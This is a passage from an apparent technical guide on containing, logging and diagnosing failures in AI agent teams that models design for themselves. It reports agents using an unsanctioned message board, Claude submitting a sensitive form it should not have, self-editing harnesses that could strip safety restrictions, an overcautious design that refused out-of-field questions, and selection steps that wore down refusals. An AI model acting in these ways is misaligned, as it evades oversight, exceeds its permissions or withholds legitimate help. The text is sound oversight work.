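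The winning workflow looked harmless. It made three separate attempts at each task, and a final step picked one of them. That step tended to prefer the most detailed attempt, and in one case it chose working malicious code over a harmless simulation. A rough calculation shows how much this alone could do. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step prefers any answer to a refusal, the team refuses only when all three attempts do:

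0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

This is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, because one model's three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. But the calculation explains how a team can lose most of its refusals without any instruction to ignore them. A reviewer reading this workflow would have seen three attempts and a choice between them, which is a common and sensible design.

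Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised refusals only slightly, to 13.1%. The experiment covers one model and one search, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, found no general decline in safety. They ran three searches that considered only capability, then gave the resulting designs harmful questions strengthened with known attack techniques. They compared each design with the hand-made one that had scored best on the same capability test. The searched designs gave a larger share of safe answers than the hand-made ones after the searches on reading comprehension (39.4% against 31.2%) and general knowledge (58.0% against 17.8%), but a smaller share after the search on graduate-level science (43.8% against 55.6%). Rosser and Foerster call the effect on safety insignificant, but the separate results look more like an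 unpredictable effect than no effect. A search that doesn't measure safety may produce safer or less safe designs, so an overseer has to test them.

Capability scores can't replace that test. When Rosser and Foerster deliberately searched for unsafe designs, the worst one gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time but still scored 67.7 on reading comprehension, well within the range of the hand-made designs.

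Their main experiment searched for both qualities at once. In each of 20 rounds, a meta agent wrote ten new designs by altering an earlier one or combining two. The program grouped similar designs and drew on those in each group that no other design could beat on one score without doing worse on the other. Rosser and Foerster report that safety improved by an average of 79.4% over the safest hand-made design, which gave safe answers 40.8% of the time. That average combines gains of about 111%, 107% and 21%, from selected designs that gave safe answers 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2% of the time. The margins of error for the lowest of these three scores overlap with those for the hand-made design.

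The safer designs did worse on other tests. The design with 86.0% safe answers scored 62.0 on reading comprehension, while the best hand-made design scored 78.0. Another design gave 95.2% safe answers, largely by apologizing and declining any question outside its field. It scored 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, where every hand-made design scored more than 85%.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) similarly suggests that, for an agent that rewrites its own program, safety tests be added to the ability tests, so that each new version must pass them before it designs the next one. The way the scores are combined can change which design is chosen. In AgentBreeder's science search, the design that declined most questions scored 31.2 for capability, 95.2 for safety and 49.6 for helpfulness, a total of 176.0. The design that Rosser and Foerster preferred scored 36.8, 49.2 and 86.8, a total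 of 172.8. Choosing by total score would have favored the unhelpful design, which they excluded by a separate rule. An overseer can avoid this by setting a minimum for each score.

### Flawed designs saved and reused

Saving a design that worked is sensible, but it also saves the design's faults. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive of files. The second task was similar but needed more care, for example because file names in the archive pointed outside the folder where the files belonged. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent skipped a necessary check when using a sound one. The exact rate is uncertain because each model faced only 25 cases and another model judged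 the results, but it is high enough that nobody should reuse an agent's tool in a more sensitive job without checking it again.

A design that is safe when someone saves it may also become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly revise small programs that must check permission before acting, often to make them cheaper to run. A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and reusing it until the user's digital pass changes, and this worked under the original rules. Zhang and colleagues then added a rule that made some permissions depend on a grant from someone else. Withdrawing the grant didn't change the pass, so a program that relied on the stored result kept acting without permission.

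Under the new rules, 22 of 24 programs optimized by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without authorization, though all had passed every earlier test. Programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone, and those from Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs, which checked permission every time, also stayed correct.

The old scores then kept the unsafe programs in use. In 22 of 48 longer searches, the selection program was still choosing the same unsafe program after 100 rounds, although the archive contained a correct one each time. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the archives under the new rules and continued for 60 rounds in total, no search ended with a program that failed the main safety tests, but three of the 48 programs were still unsafe on additional tests with new combinations of events.

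Rejecting a bad replacement doesn't help if the current program is also bad. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current one left the system unsafe. But an older version must pass the latest tests before the system goes back to it, because some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. If no version passes, the system should stop until one does.

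Such checking needn't cancel the benefit of optimization. Programs that went through full tests, or that the system replaced with a rechecked older version, were correct and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. However, the tasks were small and controlled, with a correct original program and reliable tests, and a company may have neither for an agent team that a model designed from scratch.

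### Isolation, rights and network access

An overseer can start by running the code in a sandbox, often a container, that holds only the files the code needs. This isolation limits the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. Hu and colleagues combined containers with manual inspection, and they added warnings to their published code for anyone who reuses it. The warnings are the weakest of these measures because they help only people who read them and then set up their own sandbox.

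Their tasks also made isolation easy, because the agents answered single questions and didn't need access to a real system. A team that updates a customer database can't do all its work in a sealed sandbox. Once the overseer connects the database, the agents can damage it, though the sandbox still protects everything else.

The limits have to be outside the code that the model writes. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools. Such an agent could remove a safety restriction written into the harness. The paper recommends placing safeguards where the agent can't change them and reviewing the new code before use. The same applies to a designer model, because a limit on agents that is written into one script may be missing from the next.

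Claude Code also gives the coordinating script no access to files or the command line. A script that tries to load outside code with `import()` fails before the run starts. The script therefore can't delete the wrong files directly if it contains a wrong path. But it can include that path in an agent's instructions, and the agent may have the tools to act on it.

Each agent therefore needs its own rights. In a fixed team, people can assign these rights role by role. When a model invents the roles, the overseer can define a few sets of rights, such as "read only" and "edit a copy", and let the designer model pick one for each agent, so that an invented role can't have rights that nobody considered.

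Without such separation, all agents tend to get broader permissions for the sake of convenience. Anthropic suggests that users allow the tools their agents need before a long run, so that permission requests don't interrupt it. The overseer should check these tools closely, because a tool that one agent needs may become available to all of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews what agents do and doesn't treat a script's instructions as a request from the user. A script therefore shouldn't be able to authorize a deletion just by telling an agent to carry it out.

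Even when agents have separate access rights, one that can read private data may pass it to another that can send it outside the system. Network limits reduce this risk by allowing connections only to approved addresses, or by routing all traffic through a program that logs and restricts it, as Lu and colleagues do for calls to language models. Data can still leave through an approved address, for example in a message to a permitted service.

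Network limits also block code that agents might otherwise download. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples. When instructed to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%. Restricting downloads to packages that people have approved is much more reliable than asking the agent to judge which packages are safe.

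### Caps, trials and approval

Caps limit how long a mistake can continue. Claude Code's limit of 1,000 agents per run would stop the doubling script in its ninth round, but at 50 cents an agent the company would already have spent about $500. A cap on spending is therefore more useful than a cap on agents alone. Neither cap would prevent an agent from deleting the wrong folder, because that takes only one agent and a few cents.

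A subscription's usage limit is a poor substitute for a spending cap. In Claude Code, an interactive run that reaches the limit can wait for it to reset and then continue by itself, up to twice. Administrators can turn workflows off for the whole organization, but this doesn't stop runs that have already started, so someone has to know how to stop those individually.

Caps can also destroy good work. Several agents in the Meta-Agent Challenge scored zero because they hadn't saved partial answers when time ran out. An overseer should require agents to save results as they go, so that the company loses only the unfinished part when an agent reaches a cap.

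A trial on a small part of the task shows what a full run is likely to cost and reveals common faults cheaply. Anthropic recommends trying one directory before a whole project. However, a small trial usually misses rare faults. If one of 40 handlers causes a problem, a trial on four chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting the only copy of a file. A person should approve these just before they happen, when the exact message or payment is known. In Claude Code, the team can prepare the action in one workflow and carry it out in another after approval. Separating the two also helps prevent repeated actions. If an agent fails and the user relaunches the run, Claude Code reruns every agent that started after the failed one, including those that had finished, so any emails they had sent could go out twice.

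People who have to approve too many actions or scripts will probably stop reading them, and a summary written by the agent team may leave out what is wrong.

### Containing the route-handler teams

The fixed team of five needs most of these protections too, though some are easier to set up.

| Protection | Fixed team of 5 | Model-written team of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | A container with a copy of the code | The same |
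| Coordinating script without file or shell access | Useful, but people have already tested the script | Needed, because the script is new |
| Separate rights | Set once for each of the four roles | Set in the template, or chosen from approved sets |
| Network limits | Access to the model service only | The same |
| Caps | Steps and spending | Steps, spending and number of agents |
| Trial on a small slice | After a change of plan or model | Also before the first full run of every new script |
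| Approval | Before anyone changes the live service | The same |

In both teams, checkers and reviewers only need to read files, so they should have tools for opening and searching files but no command line. A command line that can search files can usually delete them too. Making the copied files read-only adds a second barrier in case someone misconfigures the tools. The reporter doesn't need to write files either, because it can return its report as text for an ordinary program to save.

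Read access still carries some risk. If the code contains passwords or keys, a checker may send them to the model provider or repeat them in the report, so the company should remove them from the copy first.

A trial with four handlers uses ten agents: one to read the shared code, four checkers, four reviewers and a reporter. Suppose the first agent and the reporter cost $1 together and the other eight cost $2, or 50 cents per handler. The full audit should then cost about

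$1 + 40 × $0.50 = $21.

The company could set the spending cap at $30, which would allow a few restarts and a longer report but stop a runaway script early.

If the company later wants agents to add the missing checks, it should use a separate workflow and keep the auditing team read-only. In the new workflow, each agent would edit its own copy of one file, and an engineer would review the changes before they reached the live service.

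None of these limits would catch a checker that wrongly clears a handler. That may be the most harmful mistake in this task, because customers' invoices would stay exposed while the company believed they were safe. The reviewers and the ten-handler test have to catch it, and the test must be updated as the service changes. Suppose the company freezes the checkers' instructions in March, then in June lets customers give their accountants access to invoices. A checker following the old instructions might then accept a handler that still admits an accountant after the customer has withdrawn access. The company should add such cases to the test and rerun it whenever the access rules change. If no version of the instructions passes, current or earlier, engineers should audit the handlers by hand until one does.

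## Recording who was on the team and what each member did

Suppose a customer discovers in June that a former accountant can still open its invoices. The company has to find out which checker cleared that handler, what instructions the checker had and whether a reviewer looked at the checker's finding. The agents stopped existing when the run ended, so the company has to rely on the records it stored.

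In a fixed team, a log entry can be as short as "reviewer, 10:42, accepted finding 12" if the company also keeps every version of the plan, because the plan contains the reviewer's instructions, tools and place in the team. The plan also includes a reviewer in every run, so a log without a reviewer entry means that something went wrong.

The same entry is hard to interpret in a self-organizing team. The designer model may have written the reviewer's instructions for this run only, so the role name says little about what the reviewer did. If the log has no reviewer, the agent may have failed, or the designer model may never have created one. A self-organizing team therefore also needs a record of how it was formed.

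### The fields of a team record

The first four fields describe the run as a whole, and the others apply to each agent.

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, who sent them and when, and the input, such as the list of 40 files and the version of the code |
| Designer model | Its name, exact version and settings, and the instructions it worked from |
| Design | The full text of the script, graph or instructions, and its hash |
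| Approvals | Who approved the design, when, and the hash of the version they saw, or the rule that let the run start without a person |
| Parent | The agent or script step that created this agent |
| Instructions | The exact text the agent received, with file names and other values filled in |
| Model | The model that the design requested and the one that ran |
| Tools and rights | The tools the agent had, and which files, accounts and addresses it could reach with them at the time |
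| Connections | Whose output the agent received, and who received its own |
| Start and end | Both times, and whether the agent finished, failed or had to be stopped |
| Retries and substitutions | Every attempt and the reason for it, and any change of model or tool |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single letter gives a different result. If someone adds `.filter(Boolean)` to a script after an engineer has approved it, the hash of the script that ran won't match the hash of the approved version, and a program can detect this without anyone rereading the script. The company has to keep the text as well, because nobody can recover the design from its hash.

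The parent field matters most when agents can create other agents. If a loop has created 500 agents, investigators can follow the parent fields back to the step where the loop began.

The record of connections between agents should be based on the messages they actually sent, because agents can find routes that the design doesn't contain. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) cites an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research into an OpenAI evaluation. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A list of connections copied from the design would have missed all of this traffic.

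The program that runs the agents should write the record, because an agent that logs its own work can leave steps out of the log. The program should also store the record where the agents can't edit it.

Some teams have no complete design to store before they run. For Kimi Agent Swarm, saving each call the orchestrator makes to create an agent records most of how the team was formed. Under Dochkina's Sequential protocol, the record must include the role each agent chose and the earlier work it had read when it chose.

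### A sample record with one failed checker

This is part of a record, with invented names and values, for the 81-agent second workflow of the route-handler audit.

```yaml
run: access-audit-11
request: "Find handlers with missing access checks"
requested_by: J. Okafor, 3 November 2026, 09:02
input: 40 files, code version 8d41c7
designer: model A, version 2026-10-02
design: access-audit.js, hash 5e0b...91
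approved: R. Lind, 09:12, hash 5e0b...91
agents: 81 expected, 80 started

- agent: checker-16                # accounts.ts
  parent: access-audit.js, checking step
  instructions: stored text, hash a7c2...0d
  model: requested B, ran B
  tools: open file, search files
  rights: read only, copy of the code
  received_from: shared-code report
  sent_to: reviewer-16
  time: 09:14:05 to 09:15:40
  retries: 0
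  result: no access check on account deletion

- agent: reviewer-16               # accounts.ts
  parent: access-audit.js, review step
  instructions: stored text, hash 19fe...b3
  model: requested C, ran B (C not on approved list)
  tools: open file, search files
  rights: read only, copy of the code
  received_from: checker-16
  sent_to: reporter
  time: 09:15:41 to 09:17:02
  retries: 0
  result: confirmed

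- agent: checker-17                # invoices.ts
  parent: access-audit.js, checking step
  instructions: stored text, hash c840...6e
  model: requested B, ran B
  tools: open file, search files
  rights: read only, copy of the code
  received_from: shared-code report
  sent_to: none
  time: 09:14:05 to 09:51:30
  retries: 5 (no output)
  result: FAILED, invoices.ts not checked
```

Checker 17 stalled on its first attempt and on all five restarts. Its reviewer never started because it had nothing to review, so 80 agents ran instead of 81. Anthropic's sample script drops failed results, so nobody could tell from its output alone that `invoices.ts` went unchecked.

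The design called for reviewer 16 to run on a different model from the checker, so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistake, but its entry shows that both ran on model B. According to Anthropic, Claude Code substitutes another model when the organization's list of allowed models blocks the one requested. The review's result looks normal, but the review was probably weaker than the engineer who approved it expected.

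Claude Code's progress view already shows much of this information, including each agent's instructions, result and token use, and it marks restarted agents. It lists only recent tool calls, so a company that wants a full record has to collect one separately.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

A company that uses several agent products needs their records in a common format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how programs report what they do. Its basic unit is the span, which records when one operation started and ended and usually links to the operation that triggered it. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes a run as a tree of spans, with the run at the root, model and tool calls beneath it, and a separate, linked record for each sub-agent.

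OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields to record when an application creates or invokes an agent. In the April 2026 version, a creation span must contain the operation type and the provider. It also includes the agent's name, ID, description, version and requested model if the application has them. An invocation span, which records an agent being given work, adds a conversation ID, settings such as temperature and seed, token counts, and the model that actually answered.

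The agent's instructions, the messages and the tool definitions are opt-in, so programs record them only if someone turns this on. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. With default settings, an overseer could learn that an agent called "checker" ran for 95 seconds on a certain model, but not what instructions or tools it had.

| Team record | Closest OpenTelemetry field | What is missing |
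|---|---|---|
| Request | Input messages (opt-in) | Who sent it |
| Designer model, design and hash | None | All of it, since the version field covers a single agent |
| Approvals | None | All of it |
| Parent | The link between spans | The model that wrote the design |
| Instructions | System instructions and input messages (opt-in) | Nothing, once someone turns them on |
| Model | Requested and answering model | The reason for a substitution |
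| Tools and rights | Tool definitions (opt-in) | What the agent could reach with the tools |
| Connections | Input and output messages (opt-in) | A list of senders and receivers |
| Start and end | Times and error type | Nothing |
| Retries | None | The link between attempts |

OpenTelemetry also describes the creation span as mainly for remote agent services. When a script starts an agent inside the same program, the log may show that the agent was invoked but not that it was created. For a self-organizing team, an agent's creation is the most important event to record.

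A newer version from OpenTelemetry adds an operation for invoking a whole workflow and separates agents on remote services from those in the same program. The fields for creating an agent are unchanged, so a creation span still has no field for a creator, rights or an approval. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository. Both versions have the status "Development", and programs built for version 1.36 or earlier keep their old fields unless the user opts in to the new ones. Two products that support the standard may therefore produce different records.

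TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the fields suit developers, who want to know which software ran, but not auditors, who need to know who authorized the agent and under what limits. An organization can fill most of these gaps by adding its own fields, such as the design hash and the approver. It should also give every agent a separate name, as the monitoring company Honeycomb advises, because 40 agents called "checker" are hard to tell apart in a log.

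### Early production experience

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, is an early account of why ordinary logs weren't enough. A lead agent plans a search and creates other agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell why. The agents might have searched for the wrong words, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. A second run with the same prompt could also go differently.

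The engineers then added full tracing of the system in use, which let them diagnose such failures and fix them systematically. Anthropic gives no figures for how much faster or more often they found the cause, so the evidence is the engineers' own account of solving a practical problem.

Some faults in early versions show why the record should include the lead agent's instructions. These were short, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others did the same work on 2025 supply chains. Each agent's own log could look sensible, and someone would see the duplication only by comparing what the lead agent told all three.

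The company also had to run old and new versions of the system side by side during updates, because agents could be partway through a task when new code arrived. Two runs on the same afternoon might therefore use different instructions or tools. The date alone doesn't identify the version, so the record of each run needs a version number or hash.

### Replay through execution lineage

A company can also use stored results to avoid repeating work, but it then needs a rule for which ones still apply. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose one that they call execution lineage. They represent the work as a graph of steps, each of which may use only the inputs it has declared. Every step has an identity:

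identity = hash(the step's specification, its inputs, the identities of the steps directly before it).

If a step's identity matches that of a stored result, the system returns that result without running the model. If the specification or an input has changed, the identity changes and the step runs again. All the steps that depend on it also run again, because its identity is part of theirs. The system reuses the stored results for other branches.

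In the route-handler template, if engineers change only `invoices.ts`, its checker, its reviewer and the reporter get new identities, so 3 of the 82 agents run again. If they change the shared code, all 82 run again. If they reword only the reporter's instructions, only the reporter runs again.

Rosen and Rosen tested the method on a memo about whether a health system should offer more remote appointments. They compared the method with two ordinary agent loops that updated the old memo using the current sources. They told one of the loops what had changed. In the first test, the change concerned staff recruitment, which was irrelevant to the memo, so the right response was to leave it unchanged. In the second, someone edited the criteria behind the recommendation, so the memo needed updating.

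| | Loop | Loop told of the change | Execution lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant change** | | | |
| Memo left exactly as it was | 0 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant material added to memo | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| **Relevant change** | | | |
| New criteria reflected in memo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
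| Consistency with working documents (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Input tokens | 11,404 | 11,464 | 8,461 |
| Time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

Part of this result follows from the set-up. A program that returns a stored memo will always preserve it exactly, and the lineage system also had a map of which documents depended on which, and the loops didn't. The more informative finding is that telling a loop what had changed didn't stop it from rewriting a memo that needed no change. Lineage was slower in the second test because it reran the affected steps one after another. The evidence comes from three runs per condition with one model, GPT-5.2, on one subject. Both authors work for ThruWire and tested their own implementation.

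Execution lineage fits fixed teams and frozen designs best, because people define the steps and the model only fills them in. It also works for a model-written design once the company has stored that design. But if the designer model writes a new script for the same task, the steps may have different specifications, and few of the old results will match.

The method also depends on complete declarations, as Rosen and Rosen acknowledge. An undeclared input can change without triggering a new run. For example, if the specification leaves out the model's version, a run in June could return a finding that an older model made in March.

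### How Claude Code relaunches a run

Anthropic describes a simpler rule for Claude Code, based on the order in which agents started. When a user relaunches a run, Claude Code reuses the results of the agents that started before the first one that failed or whose instructions have changed. It runs that agent and every later one again. Suppose a script starts agents A, B, C and D, and only B fails. On relaunch, A's saved result comes back at once, and B, C and D run again. If the user edits the script to start A, C, B and D, the second agent no longer matches the previous run, so again only A keeps its result.

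If C and D don't depend on B, execution lineage would have kept their results. Claude Code's rule doesn't need a map of dependencies, but it repeats more work. If the 17th of 40 checkers fails in the corrected audit script, a relaunch reuses 16 results and runs 24 checkers. Some of those 24 may have finished the first time and may reach a different conclusion the second time. The record should keep both sets of results, or nobody will be able to explain why a handler passed in the first run and failed in the second.

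The rule can also reuse outdated results, because it compares agents' instructions but not the files they read. If an engineer repairs `accounts.ts` and relaunches the audit with the same instructions, the audit reuses the checker's old finding. To avoid this, the company should start a new run after any change to the code, or put the code version into every checker's instructions so that the instructions change whenever the code does.

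Relaunching works only if the script makes the same calls each time. Claude Code therefore stops a script with an error if it tries to read the clock or draw a random number. A script that wrote the current time into A's instructions would change them on every relaunch, so no saved result would match. A script that picked ten handlers at random for a second review would pick a different ten. The user can instead pass in a date or a list of randomly chosen files as input, which also records the value.

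These restrictions apply only to the script. The agents it starts can still read the clock, and their answers still vary, so a relaunch reproduces only the saved part of a run.

Saved results are also tied to a session. A user who reopens the session can relaunch the run from them, but in a new session the workflow starts from the beginning. If the results have disappeared, relaunching the earlier run fails with an error. A company that wants to replay a March audit in June should therefore copy the results to its own storage.

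### Reasons, permission and private data

A complete log of actions doesn't explain why an agent took them. It can show that checker 16 opened `accounts.ts` and reported a missing check, but not why the checker missed a similar fault further down the file. Storing the model's written reasoning may help investigators locate an error, although that text can leave out what led to the answer.

A log of actions also does not show whether the agent had permission to take them. An agent may have deleted a file because it had a tool for doing so, even though nobody had agreed to the deletion. Goli, an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, recommends that a separate program decide whether each sensitive action may go ahead and record the decision, the version of the rules, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The record would then also include the agent's rights at that moment, which may differ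 from those it had when the company set it up. Goli's article is an opinion piece without data, but the distinction between what an agent did and what it was permitted to do is sound. She does not recommend the same level of detail for every agent, since one that summarizes public documents can do less harm than one that moves money.

The fullest records are also the most sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from a model are likely to contain personal data and that instructions may contain sensitive information. In the route-handler audit, any password that a checker quotes from the code would also end up in the log, which may have more readers than the code. A company that is legally required to keep logs still has to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

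One compromise is to monitor the structure of a run and restrict access to its contents. Anthropic's engineers did this with its research system, following patterns in agents' decisions and interactions without monitoring individual conversations. The structure is enough to detect that a reviewer never started, but not that its instructions were useless, so someone needs a way to open the contents when there is a reason to.

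Replacing private text with its hash may not keep it private. For example, anyone can compute the hashes of all possible eight-digit customer numbers and look for a match. The company would do better to remove such data or encrypt it.

### Reading the record in time

Logs help detect problems only if someone reads them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), one such submission happened on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

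Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026 that the company identified only after finding transcripts in August that an earlier search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged.

Monitoring during a run can be much faster. Goli reports that the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and contained the incident within an hour. The difference is probably due more to someone watching for a specific signal than to the amount of data stored.

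For the route-handler team, a program can check every record as soon as the run ends. It would compare the hash of the script that ran with the approved hash, the number of agents with the number expected, and each agent's model and rights with those in the design. In the sample run, it would flag the substituted model and the missing reviewer, so an engineer could check `invoices.ts` by hand that morning.

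## Finding the agent or design choice that caused a failure

Failure attribution means finding out which agent caused a failure, or whether the script did. In the sample run, it was easy to see why `invoices.ts` went unchecked, because checker 17's entry ended in "FAILED". Most mistakes are not marked this way. A checker that overlooks a missing access check returns a normal report, its reviewer may confirm the report, and all 81 agents then seem to have done their jobs.

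### Decisive errors

Most research on the subject looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The definition comes from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed runs. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Write τ[t] for the same run with step t corrected and every later step carried out afresh. Then

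decisive step = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[t]) = 0.

The agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

Suppose a checker overlooks the missing access check in `refunds.ts` and its reviewer agrees. Correcting either agent would have saved the audit, so the word "smallest" makes the formula pick the checker, which acted first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, that agent is responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed it. Under this rule, the reviewer is responsible.

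Both answers are reasonable, but they lead to different repairs. An overseer should choose a rule before looking at any logs. In a team with a reviewer for every handler, Chen and colleagues' rule will assign most missed faults to reviewers.

The corrected run, τ[t], never took place. An investigator can read the log and imagine how that run would have gone, or carry it out by replay. Reading the log takes far fewer resources, and most published accuracy figures measure how well a language model does it.

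### What the Who&When figures can't settle

Who&When contains 184 failures, 126 from teams that a program generated and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Experts spent 84.3 hours labelling the responsible agent and decisive step for each failure, or about 27 minutes per failure.

The dataset's creators then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. When the model was given the right answer to the task and read the whole log at once, it named the responsible agent in 54.33% of cases from generated teams (chance 29.10%) and 55.17% of cases from the hand-built system (chance 12.00%). Finding the exact step was much harder. The best method was right in 25.51% of cases from generated teams (chance 19.06%) and 7.02% of cases from the hand-built system (chance 4.16%).

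These figures could be used to argue that failures are easier to trace in either kind of team. Models found the step that caused the failure far more often in generated teams, but they beat chance by a wider margin when naming the responsible agent in the hand-built system. The logs are also too different to compare. Generated logs had at most ten steps, while some hand-built ones had 130. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues report averages of 8.72 steps and 3.63 roles for generated teams, and 50.00 steps and 6.59 roles for the hand-built system. The tasks differed as well, so what looks like an effect of team design may be due to longer logs and harder tasks.

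Some failures in Who&When may be impossible to attribute because its logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judge that for at least 21% of the failures, developers can't reliably identify the cause from such logs.

### Newer models and methods

The original results come from models of 2024 and 2025. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, improved on them by training a small model for this task. They collected runs from six frameworks, ranging from MetaGPT, which is designed by hand, to AFlow, which searches for designs. For each failed run, a model given the right answer proposed a small correction to the earliest step, and the program reran the rest. If the run still failed, the program tried each later step in turn until a correction worked. In successful runs, they corrupted one action and kept the run if it then failed. This produced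 more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train AgenTracer-8B.

One of their cases shows why attribution is hard. A team had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in one quarter and wrongly answered "North". An untrained version of the same small model identified a code error at step 6 as the cause. The actual cause was at step 2, where an agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for this only appeared at step 11.

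Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested much newer general models on Who&When.

| Correct answers, % | Generated: agent | Generated: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 29.10 | 19.06 | 12.00 | 4.16 |
| Original methods | 54.33 | 25.51 | 55.17 | 7.02 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 69.62 | 42.86 | 69.10 | 20.68 |
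| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08 | 52.38 | 67.86 | 35.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.90 | 46.03 | 78.57 | 39.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.67 | 50.79 | 82.14 | 35.71 |

Models have improved a lot, especially on the long hand-built logs, but the best of these models still picks the wrong step in nearly half of the short logs and about 60% of the long ones. Small differences between models mean little, because the percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 cases. For example, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by a single case in the last column.

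Better prompting also helps, though not always for the reason its inventors give. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short list of suspicious steps, then had it choose a culprit from the whole log without seeing the task's right answer. Step accuracy reached 33.33% for generated teams and 27.78% for the hand-built system. When they filled the list with random steps, accuracy for generated teams was still 31.75%, so selecting suspicious steps added almost nothing there. A well-chosen list did help on the hand-built system's long logs, where random steps gave only 14.81%.

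A model's internal activations may also contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier picked the right step in 47.62% of generated-team cases, compared with 14.29% for the best prompting method on the same model. Part of the gap reflects training, because only the classifier had learned from labelled failures. An organization that hosts its own models and has labelled some past failures could try the method.

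### A closer comparison of the two kinds of team

Chen and colleagues built a dataset that allows a better comparison. They ran Captain-Agent, in which a controller assembles a new team for each task, and Magentic-One, which uses a fixed team, on questions from the same two sources. The dataset contains 85 failures of generated teams, averaging 20.5 model calls per run, and 91 failures of the fixed team, averaging 29.3. Another 44 failures come from a single coding agent. Each log includes the agents' inputs and the system's set-up.

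GPT-4o, working as an agent that could look up any step, named the responsible agent in 67.1% of generated-team cases and 67.0% of fixed-team cases. It found the responsible step in 30.6% and 30.8% of cases, respectively. This is the best evidence so far that a generated team need not be harder to diagnose if the record is complete. However, the comparison covers only one system of each kind, and with so few cases it could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. The labels are also uncertain, since the human experts' agreement before they discussed their differences was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement.

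The completeness of the record affected accuracy more than the type of team did. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and set-up, accuracy across all three systems fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. Missing records matter most for a self-organizing team, because it has no permanent plan that could supply the missing information.

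The two teams also failed at different points. Captain-Agent's decisive errors were spread over the whole run, as one would expect when a model chooses members and revises plans along the way. Magentic-One's errors clustered in the early steps, where the orchestrator plans and assigns work. GPT-4o located only 8% of these early errors, compared with 19% of those in the middle and 52% of the late ones. A human investigator of such a team should therefore start with the plan, even if the log contains a more obvious error near the end.

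### Replay with one step changed

A log can show that a reviewer skipped a file and that the audit failed, but not that the audit would have succeeded if the reviewer had read it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label assigned from a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want investigators to test a suspected cause by restoring the run at that point, changing one thing and continuing.

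The company needs the stored design for this, because a redesign could change the team as well as the suspected step. It also needs the stored results of every earlier step, so that the later agents start from the same material.

One successful replay proves little, since the new run may have succeeded by luck. The overseer should replay the unchanged run as well and compare the two:

effect of the step = success rate with the step changed − success rate with the step unchanged.

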